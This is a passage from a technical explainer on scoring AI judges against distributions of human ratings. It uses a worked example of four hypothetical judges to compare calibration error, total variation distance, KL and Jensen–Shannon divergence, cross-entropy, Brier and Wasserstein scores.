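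This needs only one rating per item. When there are several, the evaluator can use their observed frequencies *p̂* instead. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, calls this variant Dist-ECE. Both variants estimate the same quantity, but more ratings per item make the estimate steadier.

In the worked example, Judge A gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.99 on every item, but 75% of ratings choose it, so the judge's error is 0.24. Judge B gives it 0.75 on every item, which matches the overall share of ratings, so its error is 0. Judge C's error is also 0. Judge D is exact on the easy half and 0.15 too low on the contested half, so its error is 0.075. With two options, the gaps for "not acceptable" are always the same size.

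If each item has only one rating, that rating is also the majority label, and in the example the two versions of calibration error coincide. They drift apart as the panel grows:

| Reference label | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random rating | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Majority of three | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.135 |
| Majority of five | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
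| Majority of the whole population | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.325 |

Here, collecting more ratings makes the exact judge look steadily worse and the overconfident one look better, even though more ratings normally improve an evaluation. A published ECE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many ratings went into each label.

Kohli's results show such a reversal in real data. He trained two versions of the language model DeBERTa on ChaosNLI items, one on majority labels and the other on the label frequencies among the 100 raters, and tested both on 467 other items. The version trained on majority labels had a lower ECE against the majority label, 0.036 compared with 0.098, but a higher Dist-ECE, 0.090 compared with 0.031. Temperature scaling reduced its Dist-ECE only to 0.083.

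Averaging over options lowers the maximum possible error on longer rating scales. The absolute differences between two distributions add up to at most 2, so with *K* options the average error can't exceed 2/*K*. This maximum is 1 with two options, 0.4 on a five-point scale and 0.2 on a ten-point scale. An error of 0.05 is therefore a much worse result on a ten-point scale than on a yes/no question.

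### Why Judge B scores zero

Judge B has a perfect calibration score even though its probabilities carry no information about individual items. It overestimates the share of people who accept a contested response by 0.15 and underestimates the share who accept an easy one by the same amount. Judge B gives both kinds of response the same probability, so they fall in the same group and the errors cancel.

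*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) explains that a calibrated predictor gives each item the average of the true distributions over some group of items that it doesn't tell apart. These groups can be arbitrarily coarse. A predictor that gives heads a probability of 50% is calibrated whether it knows that a coin is fair or can't distinguish two coins with opposite biases. Researchers call the error from averaging within groups the grouping loss.

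Pairs of ratings can reveal this error, but single ratings can't unless the evaluator has some other way to tell the items apart. Johnson and colleagues give a model one person's answer before it predicts another's. If the model's prediction already equals *p*, the first answer can't improve it. Seeing the first answer would improve Judge B's predictions but not Judge C's. Over all items, 75% of ratings are "acceptable", but once one rater has said "acceptable", the chance that a second rater agrees is (0.9² + 0.6²) / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.78, because the item is then more likely to be an easy one. The size of Judge B's hidden error can be calculated from this increase, since 0.75 × (0.78 − 0.75) = 0.0225, which is 0.15².

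Something close to Judge B occurs in practice. Kohli also trained DeBERTa on targets that gave the majority label 0.8 and each of the other two labels 0.1, however the raters had voted. This technique, label smoothing, cut Dist-ECE from 0.090 to 0.050, but it didn't make the model's uncertainty a better guide to which items were contested. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the raters' disagreement was 0.46, compared with 0.49 without smoothing and 0.64 for the model trained on the observed frequencies. An evaluator who looked only at Dist-ECE would have wrongly concluded that smoothing helped the model identify contested items.

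### Choosing the bins

Both versions of calibration error need bins because a judge rarely gives exactly the same probability to many items. If the bins have equal width, an overconfident judge puts most items into the outermost bins and leaves a handful in each of the others, where the observed shares are very noisy. Bins with equal numbers of items avoid this. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) found in simulations based on image classifiers that equal-count bins gave less biased estimates than equal-width bins, which were more popular.

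Equal-count bins also have a drawback for AI judges that state their probabilities, because these judges tend to give round numbers. If a judge gives 80% for 300 of 500 items, ten equal-count bins split those 300 into about six groups with identical predictions. The split adds noise but no information, so it is better to give each common value its own bin.

Wide bins hide errors that cancel. A judge that gave 1.00 to the easy items and 0.50 to the contested ones would be wrong by 0.10 everywhere, but with one bin its average prediction would be 0.75 and its measured error would be zero. Binning can therefore only make the error look too small when data are unlimited, but when data are limited, narrow bins contain few ratings and usually make it look too large. In simulations, Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the number of items. Futami and Fujisawa (2024),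 in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive upper limits on the bias for both kinds of bin and the number of bins that minimizes these limits.

Roelofs and colleagues also propose a rule that sets the number of bins automatically. It starts with two equal-count bins and adds more as long as the observed shares keep rising from each bin to the next, on the assumption that higher confidence should go with higher accuracy. They tested it by choosing among three correction methods for each of ten image classifiers. The new rule picked the best method for seven classifiers, and the usual ECE with 15 equal-width bins did so for three. Bin choice can therefore change a practical decision, although ten cases are few and which method was best was itself an estimate.

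### Why the estimates are too high

Suppose a calibrated judge gives 50 items a probability near 0.6 and each item has one rating. The share of "acceptable" ratings is 0.6 on average, but it varies by chance with a standard deviation of

σ = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.069.

Chance makes the gap positive as often as negative, but calibration error uses its absolute value, so these deviations don't cancel. Even a judge with no error has an average absolute gap of σ√(2/π), or about 0.055.

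*Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) calls this folding, because the absolute value folds the negative half of the distribution onto the positive half. The paper is about medical risk predictions, but the arithmetic is the same. The bias is largest when the true gap is zero and almost disappears once the true gap exceeds about two standard deviations, because chance then rarely flips the sign of the measured gap.

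The best judges' scores are therefore inflated most. Suppose an evaluator has 500 items with one rating each, and uses five bins of 50 for each half of the worked example. Judge C's expected score is then about 0.045 when it should be 0, and Judge D's is about 0.092 when it should be 0.075. Judge C still scores better on average, but by less than it should. With one bin of 250 for each half, Judge C's expected score falls to 0.020.

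Sample size matters in the same way. If a judge is equally well calibrated on 2,000 English responses and 100 Welsh ones, its measured error tends to be larger on the Welsh ones. An evaluator who compares the two errors directly might conclude that the judge is worse at Welsh.

One correction estimates the bias and subtracts it. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) treats the observed share in each bin as the truth, simulates new ratings from it many times, and measures how much the simulated gaps exceed the observed one on average. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the simulation with a faster integral. Both corrections are too small when the true gap is near zero, because they start from an observed gap that is already too large. In the bin of 50 items, an observed gap of 0.055 is reduced by only about 0.017, so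 a judge with no calibration error is still assigned an error of nearly 0.04.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues also estimate the true gap by finding the one that would produce the observed gap on average. In that bin, an observed gap of 0.055 or less gives an estimate of zero. One version of this method, which shrinks all the gaps by a common factor, removed the most bias in their simulations, but it could make the estimates slightly less accurate when there was little bias to remove.

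### Estimates without bins

SmoothECE avoids sharp bin edges by comparing each prediction with the outcomes of items that have similar predictions, giving closer ones more weight. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses it for language models with a smoothing width of 0.05, so that the results resemble those from bins of that width. At this width, the distance from calibration, which is how far the predictions are from the nearest perfectly calibrated set, is at most the SmoothECE plus 0.05. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) notes that adding the average bin width to ordinary binned ECE gives a similar bound. Both bounds apply to the true values, so estimates from a sample also have sampling error.

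In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) use held-out data instead. They fit a correction to the judge's probabilities on one part of the data and keep only its direction, up or down, for each prediction. On the rest, they measure how far the ratings lie from the judge's probability in that direction. For Judge D's contested items, the correction would point upwards from 0.45. 60% of the held-out ratings would be "acceptable", so the average difference would be 0.15, which is the correct error. For a calibrated judge, the direction is random and the held-out differences average zero. A wrong direction can only lower the expected result, so on average the method gives a lower bound on the true error.

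They compared 17 estimators on 176 two-option classifiers, using artificial labels so that the true error was known. Most of the methods that use the same data for fitting and measuring overestimated the absolute error in 69% to 98% of trials. Versions of the held-out method overestimated it in 13% to 34%, and the default version's estimate was typically 84% of the true error. But plain ECE with 15 equal-count bins was about as accurate as that default version, and methods without held-out data were better at ranking models by their absolute error. The test sets had roughly 900 to 10,000 items, more than many judge evaluations have. For two-option ratings, equal-count bins are a reasonable choice for ranking judges, and the held-out method is more useful for showing that a judge is miscalibrated.

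### Measuring error on single items

Judges B and C both have a true calibration error of zero, so estimating it more accurately cannot distinguish them. Baan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing *q* with *p̂* on each item, and propose three measures.

The first compares entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is:

*H*(*q*) = −Σₖ *q*(*k*) log *q*(*k*).

Entropy is zero when all the probability lies on one option and largest when the options are equally likely. The entropy error is *H*(*q*) − *H*(*p̂*), so it is negative when the judge is more certain than people are. For one trained copy of RoBERTa, temperature scaling moved the average entropy error from −0.26 to +0.12. The model went from too certain to too uncertain, which its much-improved ECE didn't show. But entropy ignores which option has which probability. On the contested items of the worked example, *p* has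 an entropy of 0.673 with natural logarithms and Judge D's prediction has 0.688, a difference of only 0.015, even though Judge D favours the wrong option.

The second measure is the share of items on which the judge ranks all the options in the same order as people do. With two options, this is the same as accuracy. With three it is stricter, and RoBERTa scored 0.62, compared with an accuracy of 0.74. Like accuracy, it depends on the order of the probabilities, not their size.

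The third measure is the total variation distance between *q* and *p̂*. With the exact *p* in place of *p̂*, Judge C scores 0, Judge D 0.075, Judge B 0.15 and Judge A 0.24. This measure separates B from C because errors on different items can no longer cancel.

The distance also has a value for every item, so an evaluator can look at the whole range of errors. To see what a good range looks like, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and used their frequencies as a prediction. They did this twice and made a histogram of the errors each time. The two histograms were almost identical, with a total variation distance of 0.02 between them. RoBERTa's histogram was 0.50 away from the first one, and 0.45 away after temperature scaling.

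### Is total variation distance a proper scoring rule?

Baan and colleagues also list as an advantage of total variation distance that it is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if a judge gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution. Total variation distance meets this definition if the evaluator knows *p* exactly, because the distance is zero only when *q* = *p*. But scoring rules normally compare a prediction with an outcome, which here is a rating, and total variation distance is not proper when used that way.

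Suppose an item has one rating, *y*. The observed distribution puts everything on *y*, so the distance is

½ [(1 − *q*(*y*)) + Σₖ≠ᵧ *q*(*k*)] = 1 − *q*(*y*).

The expected distance is 1 − Σₖ *p*(*k*)*q*(*k*), which is lowest when the judge puts all its probability on the most common option. If raters split 60/40, an honest report of 0.6 has an expected distance of 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48, while a report of 1 has 0.40. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) works through this case for two options and shows how to make an improper score proper by scoring each judge as if it had made the report that is best for it under the improper score. Applied to this distance, the procedure yields the rate of wrong verdicts, which is one minus accuracy.

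A few more ratings don't solve the problem. With two options the distance is |*q* − *p̂*|, and the judge minimises its expected value by reporting the median of *p̂*. If 90% of raters would call an item "acceptable", five raters all do so 59% of the time, so the median is 1 and the judge does best by predicting that nobody will object. With 100 raters the median is very close to *p*. The claim is therefore nearly correct on ChaosNLI, but it fails on datasets with three to five ratings per item.

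Rewriting the formula does not help either. The average of a score over single ratings can replace the distance to *p* only if the score has an equivalent that is linear in *p*, and *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) notes that the absolute difference |*p* − *q*| has none. The squared difference does have one, and its counterpart for single ratings is the Brier score, (*q* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the rater said "acceptable" and 0 otherwise.

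| | Distance to exact *p* | Distance to one rating | Brier score, one rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.240 | 0.255 | 0.245 |
| Judge B | 0.150 | 0.375 | 0.188 |
| Judge C | 0 | 0.330 | 0.165 |
| Judge D | 0.075 | 0.345 | 0.176 |

With single ratings, total variation distance ranks Judge A first. The Brier score ranks the judges in the same order as the distance to exact *p*, although it is calculated without *p*. Even Judge C has a Brier score of 0.165, because no judge can predict every individual rating.

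## KL divergence between human and predicted ratings

The Brier score compares a judge's probability with the human ratings by subtraction. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the judge's probabilities with the human shares by division. For a single item it is

KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σₖ *p*(*k*) ln(*p*(*k*) / *q*(*k*)).

For each option, the evaluator divides the share of people who chose it by the probability the judge gave it, takes the natural logarithm, and multiplies the result by the same share. Options that nobody chose add nothing. The sum over all options is the item's divergence. The judge's score is the average divergence over all items, and a lower score is better.

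On a contested item, 60% of people say "acceptable" and Judge D gives that option 0.45, so

KL = 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.45) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.55) = 0.1726 − 0.1274 = 0.0452.

The second term is negative because Judge D gave "not acceptable" a higher probability than its share of the human ratings, but the total can't be negative. Since ln *x* is never more than *x* − 1, the negative of the total, Σ *p* ln(*q*/*p*), is at most Σ (*q* − *p*), which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. Equality holds only if *q* = *p* for every option, so a judge scores zero only if it reproduces the human distribution on every item.

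| | KL, 90% items | KL, contested items | Average KL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.144 | 1.175 | 0.660 | 100% |
| Judge B | 0.072 | 0.054 | 0.063 | 100% |
| Judge C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Judge D | 0 | 0.045 | 0.023 | 50% |

Judge D has the worst accuracy but the second-best KL divergence. Accuracy depends on whether a probability is above or below 0.5, while KL divergence changes gradually as the probability crosses that point. If a judge lowers its probability of "acceptable" from 0.51 to 0.49 on a contested item, its verdict changes from right to wrong, but its divergence rises only from 0.016 to 0.024. Judges B and D have about the same divergence on contested items, but Judge B is also wrong on the easy items.

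The averages are easier to interpret as ratios. A divergence of 0.660 means that the probability Judge A assigns to people's actual ratings is, on a geometric average, e^(−0.660) = 52% of the probability that *p* assigns to them. The figure is 94% for Judge B and 98% for Judge D.

On a contested item, 1.09 of Judge A's penalty of 1.18 comes from "not acceptable", the option it almost ruled out. This figure comes from a method in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026), which adds *q*(*k*) − *p*(*k*) to each term of the KL divergence. These differences sum to zero, so the total stays the same, but every term becomes zero or positive. Amos uses the method to avoid rounding errors when two distributions almost coincide, but it also shows an evaluator how much each option contributes to a penalty.

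For small errors, KL is roughly half the sum of (*q*(*k*) − *p*(*k*))² / *p*(*k*). Dividing by *p*(*k*) makes an error of the same size count for more when human raters rarely choose the option. A judge that overestimates the share of "acceptable" ratings by 0.05 has a divergence of 0.021 when the human share is 90% and 0.005 when it is 60%.

### Cross-entropy

KL needs *p*, which evaluators don't have. They can get the same ranking of judges from individual ratings, using cross-entropy: the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the ratings people chose. For one item and the whole population, this is −Σₖ *p*(*k*) ln *q*(*k*). Writing the logarithm of the ratio in KL as a difference gives

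KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σₖ *p*(*k*) ln *p*(*k*) − Σₖ *p*(*k*) ln *q*(*k*),

and the first sum is minus the entropy of *p*. Therefore

cross-entropy = *H*(*p*) + KL(*p*‖*q*).

The entropy depends only on the human ratings. In the worked example it averages 0.499, so the cross-entropies of judges A to D are 1.159, 0.562, 0.499 and 0.522. Any two judges differ by the same amount in cross-entropy as in KL divergence, as long as they rate the same items. *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models* (Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl, 2013) shows that every divergence derived from a proper scoring rule has this relation to its raw score, and adds that the divergence may be preferable because its ideal value is zero.

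Total variation distance is misleading when computed from single ratings, but cross-entropy is not. On a contested item, Judge D scores −ln 0.45 = 0.799 if a rater says "acceptable" and −ln 0.55 = 0.598 if the rater says "not acceptable". The average over many raters is 0.718, which is the entropy of the human ratings (0.673) plus the KL divergence (0.045). Maia Polo and colleagues can therefore describe their aim as a lower KL divergence from the human distribution and measure it with cross-entropy on human labels.

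It is hard to tell how good a judge is from its cross-entropy alone. Johnson and colleagues point out that cross-entropy can show that a model has improved but not how much room for improvement is left, because the entropy of the true distribution is usually unknown. Scores from different items aren't comparable either. Judge A's cross-entropy on the easy items is 0.470, which is better than the exact judge's 0.673 on the contested ones. Percentage improvements in cross-entropy can also mislead. Going from Judge B to Judge D cuts cross-entropy by 7% but KL divergence by 64%.

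When an item has several ratings, the evaluator can subtract the entropy of *p̂* from the cross-entropy to get KL(*p̂*‖*q*). This doesn't change the ranking of judges, but with few raters the entropy of *p̂* is too low on average, which makes the KL too high. With one rating per item, that entropy is zero, so the KL divergence equals the cross-entropy.

### Which distribution comes first

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. If *p* is the distribution of human ratings and *q* is the judge's prediction, the forward form, KL(*p*‖*q*), weights each option by the share of people who choose it, so it is large when the judge gives little probability to an option people often choose. The reverse form, KL(*q*‖*p*), uses the judge's probabilities as weights instead, so it is large when the judge gives substantial probability to options few people choose.

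Suppose people split 60/40 between two options and an AI judge gives the majority option a probability of 1. The forward divergence is infinite because the judge gives zero probability to the option that 40% of people chose, but the reverse divergence is only ln(1/0.6) = 0.51. If everyone chooses the same option and the judge gives that option a probability of 0.6, the forward divergence is 0.51 and the reverse divergence is infinite.

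The second case is very common with real ratings. None of the 100 ChaosNLI raters chose "contradiction" for the woman wearing headphones, so any judge that gave contradiction even a tiny probability would have an infinite reverse divergence from *p̂*. With five raters per item, most items have an option that nobody chose. Evaluators who use the reverse form therefore have to alter the human frequencies, while the forward form only requires the judge's probabilities to be nonzero.

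*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari et al., 2026) chooses the forward form for judging whether classifiers match human disagreement, but one of the reasons it gives is wrong. It claims that for *p* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) the reverse form is lowest at *q* = (1, 0, 0), and so would reward a model for ignoring the minority. The reverse divergence is ln(1/0.6) = 0.51 at that point, but zero at *q* = *p*. Both forms are zero only when the distributions are equal, so a judge that can report any distribution does best under either form by reporting *p*.

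The claim does hold for a judge that can report only certain distributions. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, shows that if *q* must be one of several non-overlapping components of *p*, the reverse divergence is minus the logarithm of that component's weight. If a judge had to put all its probability on one of Singh and colleagues' three options, its reverse divergence would be 0.51, 1.20 or 2.30, with the lowest value for the majority option. The forward divergence would be infinite for all three.

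Less drastic limits have weaker effects. Suppose a judge can't tell the items in the worked example apart and must give "acceptable" the same probability for all of them. The forward form is lowest when that probability is 0.75, the average share of people who chose "acceptable", which is what Judge B reports. The reverse form is lowest at 0.79, because its minimum comes from averaging the log odds instead of the shares. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that a small model trained to imitate a large one rarely has the capacity to match it exactly, so the choice of form affects what it learns.

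Singh and colleagues' other reason, that only the forward form equals cross-entropy minus the human entropy, is sound. Even careful papers can have the distributions in the wrong order, so it is worth checking the printed formula as well as the name. For example, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues derive their divergence from the logarithmic score, which puts the observed distribution first, but their formula for KL puts the prediction first.

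### Probabilities close to zero

Forward KL divergence has no upper limit. On a 60/40 item, a judge that gives the minority option a probability of 0.01 has a divergence of 1.18. At 0.0001 the divergence is 3.01, and at 0.000001 it is 4.85. Each further division of that probability by 100 adds about 0.4 × ln 100 = 1.84. By contrast, total variation distance is 0.39 in the first case and 0.40 in the other two.

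Whether this sensitivity to small probabilities is a strength depends on what those probabilities mean. If four in ten people hold a view, a judge that predicts one in a million has made a worse mistake than one that predicts one in a hundred, at least if someone will rely on those numbers. But most users would act the same way on both predictions. Token probabilities that small are also a weak guide to what the judge would do under a slightly different prompt. BERT-Large gave 0.0001 to the story explanation that 42% of people preferred. Its divergence on that item is 3.19, and would be about 1.9 lower if it had given 0.01 instead.

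A few such items can dominate an average. If a judge has a divergence of 0.05 on 99 items and 4.85 on one, its average is 0.098, and about half of that comes from the one item. Reporting the median as well as the mean makes this visible.

If the judge gives an option a probability of exactly zero, the KL divergence is infinite as soon as one rater chooses that option. Zeros are common when the judge runs only ten times per item or when it outputs "0%". Some evaluators add a small constant to every probability and rescale, as Maia Polo and colleagues do with 0.01. Others clip, raising any probability below a chosen floor to that floor. They also need to rescale after clipping, because otherwise the probabilities add up to more than 1 and the divergence can be negative.

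The size of the constant can determine the result. For a judge that assigns zero probability to the minority option on a 60/40 item, the divergence is 1.18 after adding 0.01 to both options, 2.09 after adding 0.001, and 8.54 after adding 0.0000000001. Adding a constant also helps overconfident judges even when none of their predictions are zero. In the worked example, adding 0.01 cuts Judge A's average from 0.66 to 0.50 and barely changes the other three judges' scores.

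The divergence also depends on the number of options. Suppose everyone chooses the same option and the judge gives it a probability of 1. After the evaluator adds 0.01 to each option's probability, this perfect prediction has a divergence of 0.010 on a yes/no question and 0.085 on a ten-point scale, because adding 0.01 to more options takes more probability away from the one everyone chose.

Some floors are easier to justify than others, though none is correct in general. If a judge states whole percentages, "0%" could mean anything below 0.5%, so a floor of 0.005 reflects the precision of the judge's answer. With a floor of 0.0000000001, which a programmer might add only to avoid an error, the same answer counts as near certainty that the rating won't occur.

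Interfaces that return only the most likely tokens create a similar problem. In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the distributions of AI judges with human ratings, using only the top five tokens because OpenAI's interface limited how many it returned. They describe the remaining probabilities as generally negligible, often below 0.000001. Omitting such small probabilities barely affects accuracy or total variation distance, but it can change KL substantially. If one of five raters chose an option to which the judge assigned a probability of 0.000001, that option adds 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.000001) = 2.44 to the item's divergence. If the interface doesn't return that probability and the evaluator fills in 0.01, the option adds only 0.60.

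A token missing from the list can't be more likely than the fifth token on it. For a missing option with a single spelling, this sets a minimum penalty but no maximum. When many options are missing, as on a ten-point scale, asking the judge to state its distribution is better, as is using a score that doesn't depend on tiny probabilities.

Two published KL figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same items and the papers state how they calculated them. Each paper should state which distribution came first, the base of the logarithm (base 2 gives figures 1.44 times as large as base e), the number of options and the number of raters per item. It should also give the constant or floor, because the same judge could have a KL of 1.2 with one value and 8.5 with another. Finally, it should say whether it rescaled the probabilities afterwards and how it handled options that the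 interface didn't return.

### Jensen–Shannon divergence and total variation

Several other distances avoid infinite scores. In the worked example they all rank the judges in the same order:

| | KL(*p*‖*q*) | KL(*q*‖*p*) | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.660 | 0.265 | 0.083 | 0.240 | 0.080 |
| Judge B | 0.063 | 0.071 | 0.016 | 0.150 | 0.023 |
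| Judge C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge D | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.006 | 0.075 | 0.011 |

Judge A's forward KL is ten times Judge B's, but its total variation distance is only 1.6 times as large.

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2:

JS = ½ KL(*p*‖*m*) + ½ KL(*q*‖*m*).

This divergence is always finite because *m* is zero only where both distributions are zero. Its maximum is ln 2 (about 0.693) with natural logarithms and 1 with base 2. On the 60/40 item, it is 0.143 when the judge gives the minority rating a probability of 0.01, and it rises towards 0.164 as that probability falls to zero.

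*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) uses Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how people and models label the emotions in a text. With base-2 logarithms, the average divergence was 0.30 for a version of RoBERTa trained on the task and between 0.45 and 0.59 for four general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. These numbers are easier to interpret than KL divergences because they have a maximum of 1, while KL has no upper limit.

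Units vary between papers, and sometimes within one. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports the Jensen–Shannon divergence with natural logarithms in some tables, with base 2 in another, and as its square root (the Jensen–Shannon distance) in others. It labels each version. Judge A's score on a contested item would be 0.143 with natural logarithms, 0.206 with base 2 and 0.378 as a distance.

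A sizeable error can also produce a low Jensen–Shannon divergence. If people split 50/50 and a judge predicts 20/80, the base-2 divergence is only 0.07. Some papers subtract the divergence from 1 to get a score, which here would be above 0.9. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) object in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* that this is too high for a prediction that is clearly wrong. They propose "soft accuracy", the sum of the smaller of *p*(*k*) and *q*(*k*) over all options, which equals 1 minus the total variation distance. It gives this prediction 0.7. They prove that soft accuracy is never higher than 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

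Kurniawan and colleagues also tested the measures against people's opinions, which few studies do. Eighteen lawyers read descriptions of legal problems and made about 1,250 pairwise comparisons of models' predictions of which areas of law applied. The Jensen–Shannon score and a generalised form of soft accuracy produced rankings of training methods that were among the closest to the lawyers' ranking. The researchers left out KL because they expected it to correlate highly with the measures they kept, and each text could have several correct labels. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about scores for an AI judge.

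Total variation distance is the simplest measure to interpret. It is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) treats the votes of nine AI judges on 1,000 ChaosNLI items as a predicted distribution. The average total variation distance from the human frequencies was 0.19 on the third of items where people agreed most and 0.35 on the third where they agreed least. A symmetric version of KL, which combines both directions, rose from 1.25 to 2.42. With nine votes, an option's predicted probability is either zero or at least one ninth, so computing KL requires replacing the zeros with a small positive value, and the choice of value affects both KL figures. Total variation can be computed without this adjustment, and its bias towards overconfidence is negligible with 100 ratings per item.

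### Squared error

For a yes/no question, the expected Brier score equals *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)², much as cross-entropy equals entropy plus KL. The judge can control only the second term, the squared distance. For Judge D, the sum is 0.165 + 0.011 = 0.176. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues prove that both scores are proper with any number of raters per item. Unlike KL, squared error stays finite when the judge gives zero probability to an answer that some raters chose.

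KL divergence and squared error can rank judges differently when an option is rare. Suppose 2% of people would call a response dangerous. One judge gives "dangerous" a probability of 0.0001 and another gives it 0.10. The first judge has the lower squared error, 0.0004 compared with 0.0064. But it underestimates the share of "dangerous" ratings by a factor of 200, while the second overestimates it by a factor of five. The second judge has the lower KL divergence, 0.051 compared with 0.086. A team looking for responses that a small minority finds dangerous therefore has good reason to prefer KL divergence. Squared error suits a team that wants the predicted shares to be close on average.

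### Ratings on an ordered scale

None of the measures so far accounts for the order of the options. Suppose everyone rates a response 5 out of 5. One judge assigns probability 0.6 to a 5 and 0.4 to a 4, and another assigns 0.6 to a 5 and 0.4 to a 1. Both have a KL divergence of −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51, and their total variation distances and squared errors are also equal, even though the first judge's prediction is closer to the human ratings.

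Wasserstein distance separates them. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes it as the minimum work needed to transform one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved times the distance it moves. The first judge has to move 0.4 by one point, for a distance of 0.4, and the second has to move 0.4 by four points, for a distance of 1.6. On a rating scale the evaluator can calculate it as

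*W* = Σₖ |*P*(*k*) − *Q*(*k*)|,

where *P*(*k*) and *Q*(*k*) are the probabilities of a rating of *k* or lower. This treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and it makes no sense for unordered options such as entailment, neutral and contradiction.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) also uses Wasserstein distance to compare the quality levels that judges and people assign to a set of responses. It rejects KL because KL is asymmetric and is undefined when the two distributions don't overlap.

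The Learning With Disagreements shared tasks are a series of competitions in which teams predict human ratings on common datasets. The first two editions, in 2021 and 2023, used cross-entropy, but the 2025 edition stopped using logarithmic scores. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) explain in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* that an earlier analysis had found several counterintuitive properties in cross-entropy, and that Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences, or twice the total variation distance) suited yes/no tasks better. They used Manhattan distance for irony detection and a premise-and-statement task, and Wasserstein distance for the two tasks with ordered scales, which rated sarcasm from 1 to 6 and the similarity of questions from −5 to 5.

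In the worked example, an exact prediction has a cross-entropy of 0.33 on an easy item and 0.67 on a contested one. KL divergence is zero for an exact prediction on any item, but it is still sensitive to small probabilities. The new measures are easier to read, but neither is proper with as few ratings as these items had (four for each question and four to six for each sarcasm item). The organisers' paper doesn't discuss this problem.

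Thorarinsdottir and colleagues show that Wasserstein distance tends to favour predictions that are too narrow. Suppose people's ratings of a response are spread evenly from 1 to 5, and the evaluator has one rating. A judge that reports the even spread has an expected distance of 1.6, but a judge that is certain of a 3 has an expected distance of only 1.2. More ratings reduce the problem slowly. In their simulations with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, predictions that were too narrow still scored better than the true distribution with 25 observations.

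They fix this by squaring the differences between the cumulative probabilities before adding them up, which makes the score proper with any number of ratings. In the evenly spread example, the honest judge now has an expected score of 0.8, and the overconfident one still has 1.2. The squared version also still takes the order of the ratings into account. When everyone rates a response 5, the judge that puts a probability of 0.4 on a rating of 4 scores 0.16, and the one that puts it on a rating of 1 scores 0.64.

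## How the three scores fit together

Judge A's KL divergence is 0.660 because its probabilities are too high on average and because it gives easy and contested items the same probability. Any judge's average KL divergence splits exactly into one part for each of these causes. The part due to wrong averages measures the same gap as calibration error.

### Splitting KL divergence

Take all the items to which a judge gives the same prediction *q*, and let *r* be the average of their rating distributions. For a single item,

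KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σₖ *p*(*k*) ln(*p*(*k*) / *r*(*k*)) + Σₖ *p*(*k*) ln(*r*(*k*) / *q*(*k*)),

because the two logarithms add up to ln(*p*(*k*)/*q*(*k*)). Now average over the items in the group. The sum on the left becomes the average of KL(*p*‖*r*). In the sum on the right, the logarithm is the same for every item in the group, so averaging replaces *p* with *r* and gives KL(*r*‖*q*). Over all groups,

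average KL(*p*‖*q*) = average KL(*r*‖*q*) + average KL(*p*‖*r*).

KL(*r*‖*q*) is the calibration part, which is zero if the average distribution of people's ratings within each group matches the judge's probabilities. KL(*p*‖*r*) is the grouping part, the loss from giving the same prediction to items with different distributions of human ratings.

Judge A puts all items in one group, where 75% of ratings are "acceptable". Its calibration part is 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.99) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.01) = −0.208 + 0.805 = 0.597. Its grouping part is 0.072 on the easy items and 0.054 on the contested ones, an average of 0.063. Judge D has a separate group for each kind of item, so its grouping part is zero and its whole error is in calibration. Adding the average human entropy gives the cross-entropy:

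| | Calibration part | Grouping part | KL | Human entropy | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.597 | 0.063 | 0.660 | 0.499 | 1.159 |
| Judge B | 0 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.499 | 0.562 |
| Judge C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| Judge D | 0.023 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.499 | 0.522 |

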